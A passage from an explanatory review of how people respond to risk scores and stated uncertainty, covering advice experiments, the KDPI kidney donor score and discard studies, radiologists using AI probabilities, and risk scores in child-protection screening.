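This is good evidence that a bare number isn't more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about how certain the number seems, because people might think an adviser who says only "45" is claiming to be certain, and trust the adviser less for it. The experiments mainly measured reliance, and the accuracy ratings don't show how large an error people expected.

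A range also lets people check their own guesses. In the Covid-19 experiment, about three-quarters of people had first guessed a number outside the model's range. Showing them the range increased their movement towards the model from 49% to 56%. For people whose guess was already inside the range, it reduced the movement from 43% to 37%, presumably because they saw that their own number was plausible. (In the football experiment, people inside the range relied on the model slightly more when they saw it, so this doesn't always happen.)

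A range can also make bad advice more persuasive. In one of the baseball experiments, the adviser's predictions were random and worse than the participants' own. Participants still chose them 35.4% of the time when they came with a range, compared with 31.1% without one.

Gaertig and Simmons's experiment doesn't show whether people would notice that one adviser was much less certain than another, as a clinician comparing two scores would need to. Because the 75% and 95% ranges worked equally well, Gaertig and Simmons suggest that how much uncertainty an adviser expresses may matter less than whether the adviser expresses any. But the two ranges described the same uncertainty. If about half of 100 people gave a certain answer, the standard error is about 5 people, so the 75% range extends about 6 people either way and the 95% range about 10. A reader who understood both ranges perfectly would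 respond to them identically.

When the advice was good, it was more accurate on average than the participants' own predictions, yet they usually kept their own. The number had too little influence on them, with or without a range.

### How uncertain the number seems

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave about 1,100 people a short text that contained a number. The text either left out the number's uncertainty, gave it in figures, or described it in words. Participants then rated how uncertain and reliable the number seemed and how trustworthy the writers were.

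People rated the number as more uncertain when the text stated the uncertainty in either form. The version they read accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ratings, a large effect for an experiment of this kind. So leaving out the uncertainty changes what readers believe, or at least what they report.

The ratings don't show which readers were right, though. People who have just read that a number is uncertain may repeat this when asked. The experiment also had no group that judged the same question without any number, so it can't show whether the bare number made people more certain.

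Stating uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly. In this experiment, uncertainty expressed in words lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Gaertig and Simmons cite a 2016 experiment by Joslyn and a colleague in which people trusted scientists' climate projections more when the projections included a 90% interval. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggested a reason: a forecast seems correct if the weather falls within the predicted range, whereas a single value would have looked wrong.

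### Ranges, conflicting studies and missing evidence

An estimate can be uncertain because measurements are imprecise, because studies disagree, or because hardly anyone has studied the question. *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats* (McDowell and Kause, 2021) compared how people respond to these three kinds of uncertainty. In the study, 1,717 people read online about two made-up allergy drugs. In one example, 50 of every 100 people who took a placebo had a strong allergic reaction, and participants saw the information about people who took the drug in one of four forms. They then estimated how many of 100 new patients on the drug would have a reaction, and rated how certain and reliable the information seemed. The table gives the differences in these ratings on a five-point scale.

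| Reactions per 100 people on the drug | Typical estimate | Certainty rating, compared with the single number |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | – |
| 30 to 50 | 40 | +0.02 |
| 30 in one study, 50 in another | 40 | −0.10 |
| "Not enough studies" to estimate | About 19 below the placebo figure (median for both drugs) | −0.40 |

The range and the conflicting studies made no clear difference to how certain people felt. This seems to contradict the result of van der Bles and colleagues, but the group with the single number may also have been reminded of uncertainty. Everyone had read an introduction about uncertainty in medical studies, and this group had also read that nobody could know which individuals would benefit. It's also possible that people who saw "30 to 50" thought of it as 40, which about two-thirds of them gave as their estimate.

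People also read ranges in different ways. McDowell and Kause cite an earlier experiment in which about half of the participants thought every value in a range was equally likely. Someone who reads the CRASH interval of 47.7% to 69.3% this way would think a risk of 48% just as plausible as 59%. In McDowell and Kause's own experiment, almost two-thirds of participants thought values near the middle were more likely.

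The most surprising guesses came from people who read that there were not enough studies. About half of them guessed that the drug would prevent at least 20 reactions per 100 people, and almost a fifth halved the placebo figure. Fewer than a fifth assumed that the drug would work no better than the placebo. Their guesses differed from the median by about 15 points on average, compared with 3 or 4 in the other groups.

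Three-quarters of these people could later recall the lack of evidence, and the group as a whole rated the information as less certain, less useful and less trustworthy. Yet they were about as willing to take the drug as people who saw a single number, and somewhat more willing than people who saw conflicting studies. This resembles the form of displacement in which someone knows about the uncertainty but doesn't act on it. However, McDowell and Kause had told all participants to assume that insurance would pay and that no other drug was available, so participants had little reason to refuse.

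### When forecasts disagree

Averaging conflicting estimates, such as 30 and 50, is easy but can be a poor choice when one mistake costs much more than the other. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) describes an experiment with such unequal costs, in which participants managed an imaginary Red Cross budget for protecting alpacas in Peru from the cold. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $5,000. On average, not sending blankets costs $5,000 times the chance of freezing, so sending them is better whenever that chance is above 20%.

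When participants saw a single forecast as a full probability curve, the average person started sending blankets when the chance of freezing reached about 31%. At a 25% chance, not sending them costs $1,250 on average, so people who waited for a higher chance were losing money. They could see the uncertainty, but they misjudged how much risk was worth taking. Some thought they were being careful; one participant described sending blankets at about 40% or higher as the most conservative choice.

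Participants then saw forecasts from several agencies, all described as reliable. With seven evenly spread forecasts, the average person gave the coldest about three-quarters of the weight and the mildest about a quarter. If the coldest forecast puts the chance of freezing at 60% and the mildest puts it at 10%, this person acts as if the chance were 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 = 47.5%, rather than the 35% halfway between them. The result was almost the same whether people saw all seven forecasts or only the outer limits.

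This caution weakened when most forecasts agreed. In a second experiment, 19 of the 20 forecasts were close together and one stood apart. When that one was the coldest, participants gave it an average weight of only 36%, and about four in ten gave it less than 20%.

Ignoring an outlier is reasonable if the forecasts are equally reliable and their errors are independent. If the 19 forecasts that agree are all based on the same data, together they may be little more informative than a single forecast. The participants didn't know which was the case. A nurse could face the same problem if three scores calculated from one incomplete record all indicate that a patient is at low risk, and only a colleague who has examined the patient disagrees.

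### What this predicts for triage

A nurse who sees a score of 71 probably won't take it as exact, especially if she has seen such scores fail. But a general sense that scores are uncertain won't help her decide which ones to trust less.

If a patient has no score because the data are missing, the drug experiment suggests that a nurse may guess the risk, and that another nurse may guess quite differently. If several scores agree and another gives a warning, a nurse may discount the warning.

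These are guesses about triage, because none of the experiments asked people to rank cases or to judge how likely it was that a patient scored 68 was in greater need than one scored 71. Most of the numbers also differed from risk scores. For example, a range of 30 to 60 points for a football game describes an uncertain outcome, whereas an interval around a 59% risk describes uncertainty about a probability, which is harder to think about.

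Trained staff also differ from online volunteers. In the drug experiment, people who were better at reading graphs rated the information as less certain, so clinicians who are used to statistics may be more sceptical of a bare number. They may also know which patients a score is unreliable for, which the volunteers did not. But Gaertig and Simmons note that people may tolerate less uncertainty in medical decisions and prefer an expert who makes a clear recommendation.

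Time pressure could make the number more influential. Participants in the advice experiments wrote down their own prediction before they saw anyone else's, so they could compare the two. A nurse with a full waiting room may see the score before she has formed an opinion, and may not have time to form one afterwards.

Someone reading a risk score might also be too certain of her own judgement. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* found that people allow too little for error in their own estimates, even when mistakes in one direction are worse than mistakes in the other.

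## What have single scores done to clinical decisions?

On 26 March 2012, American transplant teams began to see a KDPI, the percentile described at the start, with every offer of a kidney from a deceased donor. A computer calculated it from facts about the donor that the teams could already see, such as age, height and medical history. The score summarised this information without adding to it, so KDPI is a good case for studying what a single score does by itself.

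Teams typically have an hour to accept or decline a kidney offer on a patient's behalf. Stubblefield (2024), in *Information Processing*, reports that they accepted 10.9% of offers between 2010 and 2014. Teams turn down 16 kidneys for the median patient who dies on the waiting list. If nobody accepts a kidney within about two days, it goes to waste, which transplant researchers call a discard. Most studies of KDPI count discards.

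### From eight facts to one percentile

The current formula uses eight facts about the donor. HRSA's guide works through the example of a 52-year-old who died of a stroke. Each fact raises or lowers the total:

| Fact about the donor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Age 52 | +0.124 |
| Height 183 cm | −0.072 |
| High blood pressure | +0.111 |
| Death from a stroke | +0.074 |
| Creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL (a sign of weaker kidney function) | +0.105 |
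| Donation after the heart stopped | +0.197 |

The donor's weight and lack of diabetes add nothing, so the total is about 0.54. Raising e to this power gives 1.72, so the kidney's risk of failing is 1.72 times that of a kidney from a reference donor, a 40-year-old without diabetes. The median donor of 2022 had a value of 1.34, so this donor's risk is 1.72 / 1.34 ≈ 1.28 times the median. A table converts 1.28 into a percentile. The guide gives 46%, which must be a mistake, because a donor with above-median risk can't rank below the median. In the guide's own list of values, 1.28 falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles.

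If nobody knows whether the donor had high blood pressure, the computer uses the average for all donors, about 36% of whom had it. The donor in the example would then have a relative risk of 1.20, compared with 1.28 if the donor had high blood pressure and 1.15 if not. The percentile looks just like one based on a complete record, although the team may notice elsewhere in the file that the information is missing.

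A kidney's KDPI also depends on the choice of formula, which until October 2024 included the donor's race and hepatitis C status. With the coefficients Stubblefield lists, the formula raised a donor's calculated risk by 20% if the donor was Black and by 27% if the donor had hepatitis C. OPTN (2025), the network that runs American organ allocation, says it dropped both factors to reflect more accurately how likely kidneys from these donors are to fail. The same kidney could therefore have had quite a different KDPI in November 2024 than in September.

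KDPI is also a weak predictor. HRSA puts its discrimination at about 0.60, which means that if two transplanted kidneys fail at different times, the one with the higher KDPI fails first about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. HRSA says KDPI isn't precise enough to distinguish with high confidence between donors whose scores differ only slightly.

Its figures show how little such a difference means. The relative risk is 1.37 at a KDPI of 80% and 1.60 at 90%, so two percentile points in this range raise the risk by about 3%. If that ratio stays constant over time, a kidney with a KDPI of 86% would have only about a 51% chance (1.03 / (1 + 1.03)) of failing before one with a KDPI of 84% in a similar patient, even if the formula were exactly right.

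### The label above 85%

A kidney with a KDPI above 85% gets the label "high KDPI". HRSA's guide warns against dividing kidneys into good and bad at any cut-off, but according to OPTN, American policy requires transplant programmes to obtain a patient's written consent before the patient can receive offers of high-KDPI kidneys.

The cut-off comes from the system surgeons used before KDPI, which divided donors into "standard criteria" and "expanded criteria". The expanded group consisted of donors over 60, and donors aged 50 to 60 with at least two of three problems (high blood pressure, death from a stroke, or raised creatinine). Crannell, Perkins and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deceased donor kidneys are discarded at higher rates when labeled as high* that this group made up about 15% of all donors, so the new label went to the worst 15% by KDPI.

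Kidneys don't suddenly get worse above a KDPI of 85%. In HRSA's figures, about 66% of kidneys with a KDPI of 80% are still working after five years, compared with 61% at 90%. If survival falls evenly between those two scores, a kidney at 86% is about half a percentage point less likely than one at 85% to last five years.

### Discards after the score appeared

Soon after KDPI appeared, organ recovery organisations reported that it was making lower-quality kidneys extremely hard to place. Some suspected that surgeons feared legal liability if they used a kidney with a very high score. *Has Displaying KDPI in DonorNet® Led to a Spike in Discard Rates* (Stewart, Samana and colleagues, 2013) examined the first seven months and found little sign of a rise in discards. Among kidneys with a KDPI of 96% or more, the discard rate rose from 69.9% to 71.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.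 The rate for all kidneys fell slightly, from 18.4% to 18.0%.

Bae, Massie and Segev (2015), in *Discard of Kidneys at the Margin*, compared the two years before and the two years after the change, with about 29,000 kidneys in each period. The overall discard rate went from 18.1% to 18.4% (18.3% in their later analysis), and the rate didn't change significantly in any KDPI band.

For some kidneys, the old label and the new score conflicted. Among kidneys from donors who met the standard criteria but had a KDPI above 85%, the discard rate rose from 46.2% to 50.7%. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a discard were 1.42 times as high as before (95% interval 1.07 to 1.89). The discard rate for kidneys from expanded-criteria donors with a KDPI of 75% or less fell from 23.2% to 19.1%, although this fall could be due to chance.

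The pattern makes sense if teams were shifting their attention from the old label to the new score. Total discards hardly changed because a fall of about 37 in two years among the 899 kidneys that looked better under KDPI offset a rise of about 28 among the 627 that looked worse.

The evidence for the rise is fairly thin, though. Without adjustment, the odds were only 1.2 times as high. The researchers also made 11 comparisons. If these were independent and nothing had really changed, the chance of at least one result this striking would be about 20%. But kidneys with conflicting labels were the obvious place to look for a change, and the researchers singled them out for separate analysis.

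If the rise is real, it probably hurt patients. Bae and colleagues later found that people who received these kidneys had a 23% lower risk of death after two years than people who stayed on dialysis to wait for a low-KDPI kidney. KDPI does predict failure better than the old label, so a team was right to think somewhat less of a kidney with a score of 90%, but such a kidney can still be much better for a patient than dialysis.

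### What happened to individual offers

Discards are a crude measure because one willing team is enough to keep a kidney from being discarded. In an unpublished paper, Stubblefield instead studied individual offers, using a registry of all 28 million made over five years. His main analysis uses the 27.1 million with complete records. He also calculated KDPI for donors from before March 2012, so he could compare how closely decisions followed the score before and after teams could see it.

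Teams already preferred kidneys with a low KDPI before they could see the score, because they had most of the information used to calculate it. A kidney at the 90th percentile was about 26 percentage points less likely to be accepted than one at the 10th. After the score was displayed, this gap widened by another 1.56 points, a small change compared with the preference teams already had.

The change in discards was not statistically significant. Stubblefield suggests that a slightly lower chance of acceptance makes little difference when a kidney can be offered hundreds or thousands of times. This is plausible, but his data don't rule out a rise. He estimates that the gap in discards between the 10th and 90th percentiles widened by 1.5 points (95% interval about −0.5 to 3.5). He also counted a kidney as a discard only if no team ever accepted it, so he would have missed kidneys that a team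 accepted and then rejected on closer inspection.

The 27.1 million offers are also less evidence than they seem, because they came from only 37,546 donors and every offer of a donor's kidneys has the same KDPI. If the very small margin of error on the 1.56 points was calculated as though each offer were independent, it should be larger.

Should surgeons have followed the score more closely? Stubblefield models a team that combines its own reading of the donor's file with KDPI and gives more weight to whichever is more precise, as the clinician with two estimates did in the earlier example. A team that isn't sure how to weigh five years of age against high blood pressure would be right to give some weight to a formula based on tens of thousands of transplants. But Stubblefield treats the errors in the two readings as independent. KDPI comes from the same file the team has read, so the team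 could easily count a donor's high blood pressure twice, once in its own judgement and once in the score.

Stubblefield tested for this by comparing donors with the same KDPI. If teams judged these kidneys by the score alone, a fact such as diabetes would not affect acceptance. Before March 2012, teams were 3.7 points less likely to accept a kidney if the donor's heart had stopped before donation. Afterwards the gap shrank to 3.0 points, so decisions moved closer to the formula. For diabetes, the gap grew from about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Surgeons may have double-counted diabetes, or thought the formula gave it too little weight.

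The most troubling result concerns race. Before the score appeared in March 2012, teams were 4.4 percentage points more likely to accept a kidney from a Black donor than one from another donor with the same KDPI. The formula added risk for being Black, so a Black donor with the same KDPI had to be younger or healthier in some other way, and we would expect surgeons who ignored race to accept those kidneys more often. After the score appeared, the difference fell to 3.2 points. If OPTN was right to remove race from the formula in 2024, the score had shifted surgeons' sound judgement towards the formula's error.

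This resembles automation bias, although a comparison of two periods can't prove that the score caused the shift. Surgeons still kept almost three-quarters of their original preference, so they usually didn't take the percentile at face value.

### The same kidney with and without the label

KDPI is a percentile relative to the previous year's donors, so the risk needed for the "high" label changes every year. Crannell and colleagues used this to compare similar kidneys with different labels. They picked a narrow range of the underlying risk index (1.785 to 1.849, before division by the median) that fell above the cut-off from 2015 to 2017 and below it from 2018 to 2020. Of the kidneys in this range, 44.9% were discarded in the years when they had the label, compared with 39.1% in the years when they didn't.

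Although the average risk index was the same in both periods, the share of donors whose hearts had stopped before donation rose from 22% to 34%, and the share with hepatitis C rose from 4% to 10%. Surgeons' habits may have changed as well. For example, if they became more willing to use kidneys from donors with hepatitis C after 2017, discards would have fallen regardless of the label.

Crannell and colleagues acknowledge that the difference they found may be an effect of time. But a gradual change in habits doesn't explain it very well. In a separate analysis of donors with a KDPI between 81% and 90%, they found almost no yearly trend. Even at the upper end of its margin of error, the trend would add only about 0.04 transplanted kidneys per donor over three years, while the difference between the two periods was 0.17. A sudden change, or one that affected only certain donors, remains possible.

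That separate analysis also compared neighbouring percentiles, which gives weaker evidence for a label effect than the researchers suggest. Donors at 86% supplied 0.09 fewer transplanted kidneys each than donors at 85%, a difference that was just statistically significant. But the drop was 0.10 from 86% to 87% and 0.11 from 82% to 83%, and neither of those steps crosses the cut-off. Comparisons of wider bands don't establish a label effect either. *Identical Kidneys Are Discarded at Higher Rates When Labeled as High KDPI* (Crannell, Perkins and Kling, 2022) reports discard rates of 36.2% for kidneys from 81% to 85% and 45.1% for those from 86% to 90%, but discards rise with KDPI on both sides of the cut-off.

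A calculation error that made the displayed KDPI too high for a period provides better evidence. Crannell and colleagues describe a 2017 study of that period by Stewart and others. Kidneys that the error pushed above 85% were discarded significantly more often. When the error raised a kidney's KDPI but left it below 85%, acceptance didn't change. The error didn't change the donors, so something about crossing 85% must have mattered.

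This counts against the idea that surgeons trust the number too much. If they read a KDPI of 70% as an exact measure of quality, an inflated 75% should have deterred some of them.

### The consent form

The threshold also limits which patients can receive the kidney, because a team can accept a high-KDPI kidney only for a patient who has already signed the consent form. Patients often don't understand what they are signing. Crannell and colleagues cite interviews in which patients were confused about what KDPI means and whether they had agreed to a high-KDPI kidney.

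A smaller pool of patients leads to more discards even if no surgeon changes their mind. Suppose each team that receives an offer has a 2% chance of accepting it, independently of the others. If 100 patients are eligible, the chance that nobody accepts is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If only 50 of them have signed the form, it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Hannah Bae (not the Bae of the 2015 study) and Clemens (2026) separate the two explanations more carefully in *Diagnostic Thresholds, Written Consent Requirements, and the Utilization of Scarce Organs*. They compare otherwise indistinguishable kidneys on either side of a cut-off and find that the discard rate jumps by 2.6 percentage points at the KDPI line. They also find that the consent rule greatly reduced the number of patients who were offered a kidney before it was discarded, which can explain most of the extra discards of high-KDPI kidneys.

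Under the older system, discards jumped by 4.0 and 5.4 points at the ages where a donor became "expanded criteria", and biopsies also rose substantially. A biopsy is a further test, so the label seems to have led some people to look for more information, the opposite of what we would expect if it had displaced their uncertainty. But they may have ordered the biopsies out of routine.

The consent rule can't explain the rise in discards among standard-criteria kidneys after March 2012, because until late 2014 it applied only to kidneys labelled expanded-criteria. It also can't explain why acceptance followed KDPI more closely in Stubblefield's data, which end on 3 December 2014, just before the new allocation rules took effect.

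Australia provides a better test of the number's own effect, because it began to report KDPI with every kidney offer in 2016 but did not use it to allocate kidneys. *Insights into the labelling effect of KDPI reporting* (Sypek, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) found that teams then declined kidneys with a KDPI above 80% about 45% more often, and those in the middle range 22% more often. The share of kidneys that went unused did not change significantly. High-KDPI kidneys went to older patients with shorter life expectancies than before. Sypek and colleagues think this may have been a better use of them, since a young patient is more likely to outlive such a kidney.

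The Australian and American results are fairly consistent. Showing the score made teams pickier about individual offers, but most of the kidneys they turned down were still transplanted. The larger losses came at the 85% line, where a rule meant that a small difference in score greatly changed who could receive the kidney.

### What the clinicians believed

None of these studies asked surgeons how certain they were. A surgeon who declines a kidney at 86% may believe it is clearly worse than one at 84%. Or she may know that the two are almost the same and decline it because few of her patients have signed the form, or because she worries about having to defend using it if it fails. The discard records look the same in each case. As with the nurse and her two patients, researchers would have to ask surgeons, some with KDPI on the screen and some without, how likely the kidney at 86% is to fail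 before the one at 84%.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an experiment with an earlier generation of AI, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities for those conditions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Asking for probabilities let the researchers see how far the AI had moved the radiologists' beliefs as well as their decisions.

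The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI's probabilities did not. The probabilities improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who correctly combines the AI's probability with a radiologist's own reading, and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image, so they counted some of the same evidence twice.

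Giving the AI too little weight is the opposite of what we would expect if a confident-looking number overwhelmed people's judgement. The harm from uncertain predictions doesn't fit that explanation well either. A radiologist who was rightly 90% sure of a diagnosis may have moved towards an AI probability of 50%, which left her less certain than she should have been. Treating overlapping evidence as independent makes her too certain when the two readings agree, because she takes the AI's reading as confirmation even though it is based on the same shadow on the same X-ray.

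The experiment measured what the radiologists believed about the patient but not how accurate they thought the AI's probability was, so it can't show whether they gave that probability too little weight because they underestimated the AI or because they overestimated themselves. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it would usually be better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to have a radiologist read it with the AI's help.

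## How do caseworkers use risk scores to triage families and housing applicants?

Child-protection workers often make decisions in meetings, so researchers can record what they say about a risk score as well as what they do. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers review reports of possible abuse or neglect and either assign each report for investigation or close it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports, held soon after the county introduced a score.

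### What the team sees

The county's tool uses 460 facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection and public benefits, to score a child from 1 to 20 on the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The scores are ranks that each cover about a twentieth of children, so a score of 20 means the child is in the twentieth with the highest predicted risk.

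At the time, a child with the highest possible score, 20, had a 35% chance of removal, so about 65 of every 100 children with that score would stay at home. Children with scores below 9 had a less than 5% chance of removal. The screen shows these rates in a chart beside a dial with the score, so staff can see the aleatoric uncertainty if they look for it.

The screen doesn't show epistemic uncertainty, although there are good reasons to expect some. The developers trained the model on records from the rest of the Denver area, not Douglas County. The model also ignores the current report, so if two families have the same history, a child with a broken arm gets the same score as a child whose teacher noticed dirty clothes.

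Removal from home is also only a rough measure of danger to a child, because it depends on the agency's decisions. The meaning of a high score can change with the outcome the tool predicts. A similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, at first predicted both removals and new reports about a child. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's Department of Human Services explains that later versions predict only removal, because a high score for new reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

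### When the team has already decided

Under the Douglas County procedure, a team read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view before looking up the score. The whole review took about 12 minutes. For a trial, the county randomly chose which teams could see the score, so only some of the 207 discussions involved it.

The teams discussed the 1-to-20 score but not the percentages in the chart. Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated them. One team that couldn't decide whether to investigate looked up the score and took the 8 to mean that the tool's prediction was uncertain too. A caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

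But an 8 meant that removal was less than 5% likely, which is a fairly definite forecast. These caseworkers seem to have confused a middling score with an uncertain one. A family can score 8 on the basis of a long and complete record, or 1 when the county knows almost nothing about it. Ignoring the middle scores may still have done little harm, since the predicted removal rate differs only moderately between neighbouring middle scores.

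Teams readily accepted very high or very low scores that matched their decision. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of a caseworker questioning a score that matched the team's decision. Displacement of uncertainty seems most likely in these cases. The team and the tool had both used the family's history, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared, as it was for the radiologists who counted the evidence from one X-ray twice. However, the transcripts show only that the teams moved on to the next report, which they might have done without the score.

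When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they usually looked for reasons to discount it. Some of the reasons were good, such as that the tool didn't account for a recent divorce or an injury described in the new report. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the concerns behind the score were old and the agency had already investigated them. Other reasons were guesses. Several caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model didn't use those records.

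These caseworkers clearly doubted the scores, but they did so selectively, in ways that protected their first decision more than they corrected for uncertainty. If a team distrusts a score of 19 because it doesn't account for the new report, it should distrust a 2 for the same reason, even when it wants to close the case.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports where a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team was about to close a physical abuse report that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to reconsider because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, a team had decided to close a sexual abuse report because the agency already had an open case on the child. A score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a single investigation.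 In both cases, the score made the team pay more attention to what it didn't know, which is the opposite of displacement.

The researchers also found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate, and took this as further evidence that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The test is too imprecise to show that, because its margin of error allows the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 to be anywhere from 0.15 to 3 times the odds at a score of 1. The recordings are better evidence, although the caseworkers had only just begun to use the tool and knew that researchers would watch the recordings.

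The recordings come from a larger randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills (2026) report in *Better Together?* that the trial also found slightly shorter discussions, but could not detect effects on children because of Covid disruptions and the method of randomisation. The county randomised teams by day, so if a family was reported twice, the score could be available for the first report but not the second. The score may have shortened discussions by cutting off debate, or merely by saving the team some work.

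### When the score comes before the discussion

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in another large Colorado county, with 4,681 children. They randomised by household, and a household that was reported again stayed in its original group. The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%, but the teams again seem to have discussed only the score.

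As with KDPI, staff could already look up nearly all the information that went into the score. Its discrimination was 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children did better when the teams had the score. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% fall. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just significant (p = 0.046).

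This is encouraging but not conclusive. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes was significant at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not how to combine them. Some other combinations gave similar results, but a simple count of distinct visits gave a weaker one (p = 0.100).

The teams achieved this without following the score, seemingly by choosing better among children with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and having it didn't lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they were sent to see, compared with 6% when teams didn't have it. Children whose reports the teams closed also had somewhat less harm afterwards when the teams had the score, though this difference was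 only marginally significant.

An investigation may achieve little, which is one reason not to investigate every child with a high score. About 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the past year. A score predicts how likely a bad outcome is, but triage also depends on how much that outcome would change with help.

Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history, which let the team concentrate on what had changed. The meeting notes give this some support. When teams had the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to contain words about custody or siblings, and about 4 points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". These changes are small, and the researchers chose the word groups to fit how they thought the tool might work.

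The notes also provide the closest thing to a field measure of uncertainty in any of these studies. For 52% of the children, the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear" or "unknown". These signs of uncertainty did not become less common when teams had the score, which suggests that the score did not make teams overlook uncertainty. Almost all the reduction in harm came from the cases with these signs.

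A question mark in the notes is only a crude measure of uncertainty. It may mean that the team doubted the story, or that the note-taker didn't catch a name. It also concerns the family rather than the score, so a team could write "unclear" about a bruise and still think the 17 on the screen was exact. Because the teams wrote the notes after the score was available, the uncertain cases in the two groups may have differed in kind, even if they were equally common.

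The timing of the score may explain why it seemed to matter more here than in Douglas County. The Douglas teams saw it after they had reached a decision, so a surprising score challenged what they had just agreed on. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams heard the allegation and then the score before they deliberated, so the score could influence which facts they looked for. Hearing the score early could also anchor a team to it, but the flat relationship between scores and investigations suggests that this didn't happen much. Nobody has tested the two orders against each other in child protection.

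Staff in both counties also knew from their training that the score didn't include the current allegation, a large gap that gave them an obvious reason to keep using their own judgement. Their role might be less clear if the score included the allegation.

### When supervisors follow the score more closely

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied the stage after an investigation has begun. In a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. For the children at highest predicted risk, access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services. It changed little for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

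Unlike in Grimon and Mills's trial, decisions here moved towards the score, which indicates reliance. The fall in later reports suggests that some of this reliance was justified. But fewer reports don't prove that each placement was right, because a child in foster care is no longer at home, where a neighbour might notice a problem and report it. The result is also compatible with displacement. Placements could have increased because supervisors used the score to find cases that needed a closer look, or because they became too sure that children with high scores were in danger.

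Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found smaller effects in a large county in the western United States. The county's software could show the score to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk children and more often chose a less intrusive form of investigation. Decisions about higher-risk children didn't change. (Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial.)

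The evidence for these effects is weak. Morning teams with access to the score actually investigated more children than afternoon teams, 48% compared with 37%, so the result depends on separating the effect of the score from other differences between the sessions. The best way to do that would be to compare the two sessions before and after the score became available. The paper describes such a comparison but also says unreliable time records made it impossible.

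Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects faded even as staff consulted the score more often. They suggest that staff had learned from the score, that staff had learned to disregard it, or that the model had become less accurate. These explanations have different implications for displacement, because staff who had learned from the score would keep making decisions in line with it without looking at it, whereas staff who disregarded it would return to their old habits.

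This county's screen also added a colour to the score, from green for "very low" to red for "very high". The researchers compared children just on either side of each colour boundary, who had almost the same predicted risk. They found no difference at most boundaries, but where orange turned to red, teams investigated more children and opened more formal investigations.

That resembles the effect of the "high" label on kidneys, and it suggests that some teams treated a tiny difference in risk as a real one. But with four boundaries and two outcomes, there were eight chances to find an effect, and at the lowest boundary a higher-risk label was followed by fewer investigations. At least one of these results is probably due to chance.

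### When the score was wrong

In Allegheny County, a software fault let researchers see what staff did with incorrect scores. Call workers at the county's child-protection hotline decide whether a case needs an investigation. From August 2016, the county showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. The software scored each child in the family on two risks, being removed from home and being reported again, and displayed the highest score.

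The highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, as Smith and Winkler showed for choices in general. Each child had two estimates, so a family with three children had six chances to get a high score by mistake, while a family with one child had two. Siblings share much of their history, so the errors in their estimates probably overlap and the bias is smaller than these counts suggest. But the screen didn't show how many estimates the score was chosen from.

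If any child scored at least 18 for removal, the case also received a "mandatory" flag, but a call worker could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the fault, in which some of the computer's requests for information wrongly returned zero, as if a parent had no past contact with the agency. The displayed scores were usually right or nearly right, but some were far off. The county discovered the problem only later. The researchers recalculated the scores so they could compare the ones call workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

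| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Should have had the flag, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had the flag, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Displayed the flag, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Displayed the flag wrongly | 57% |
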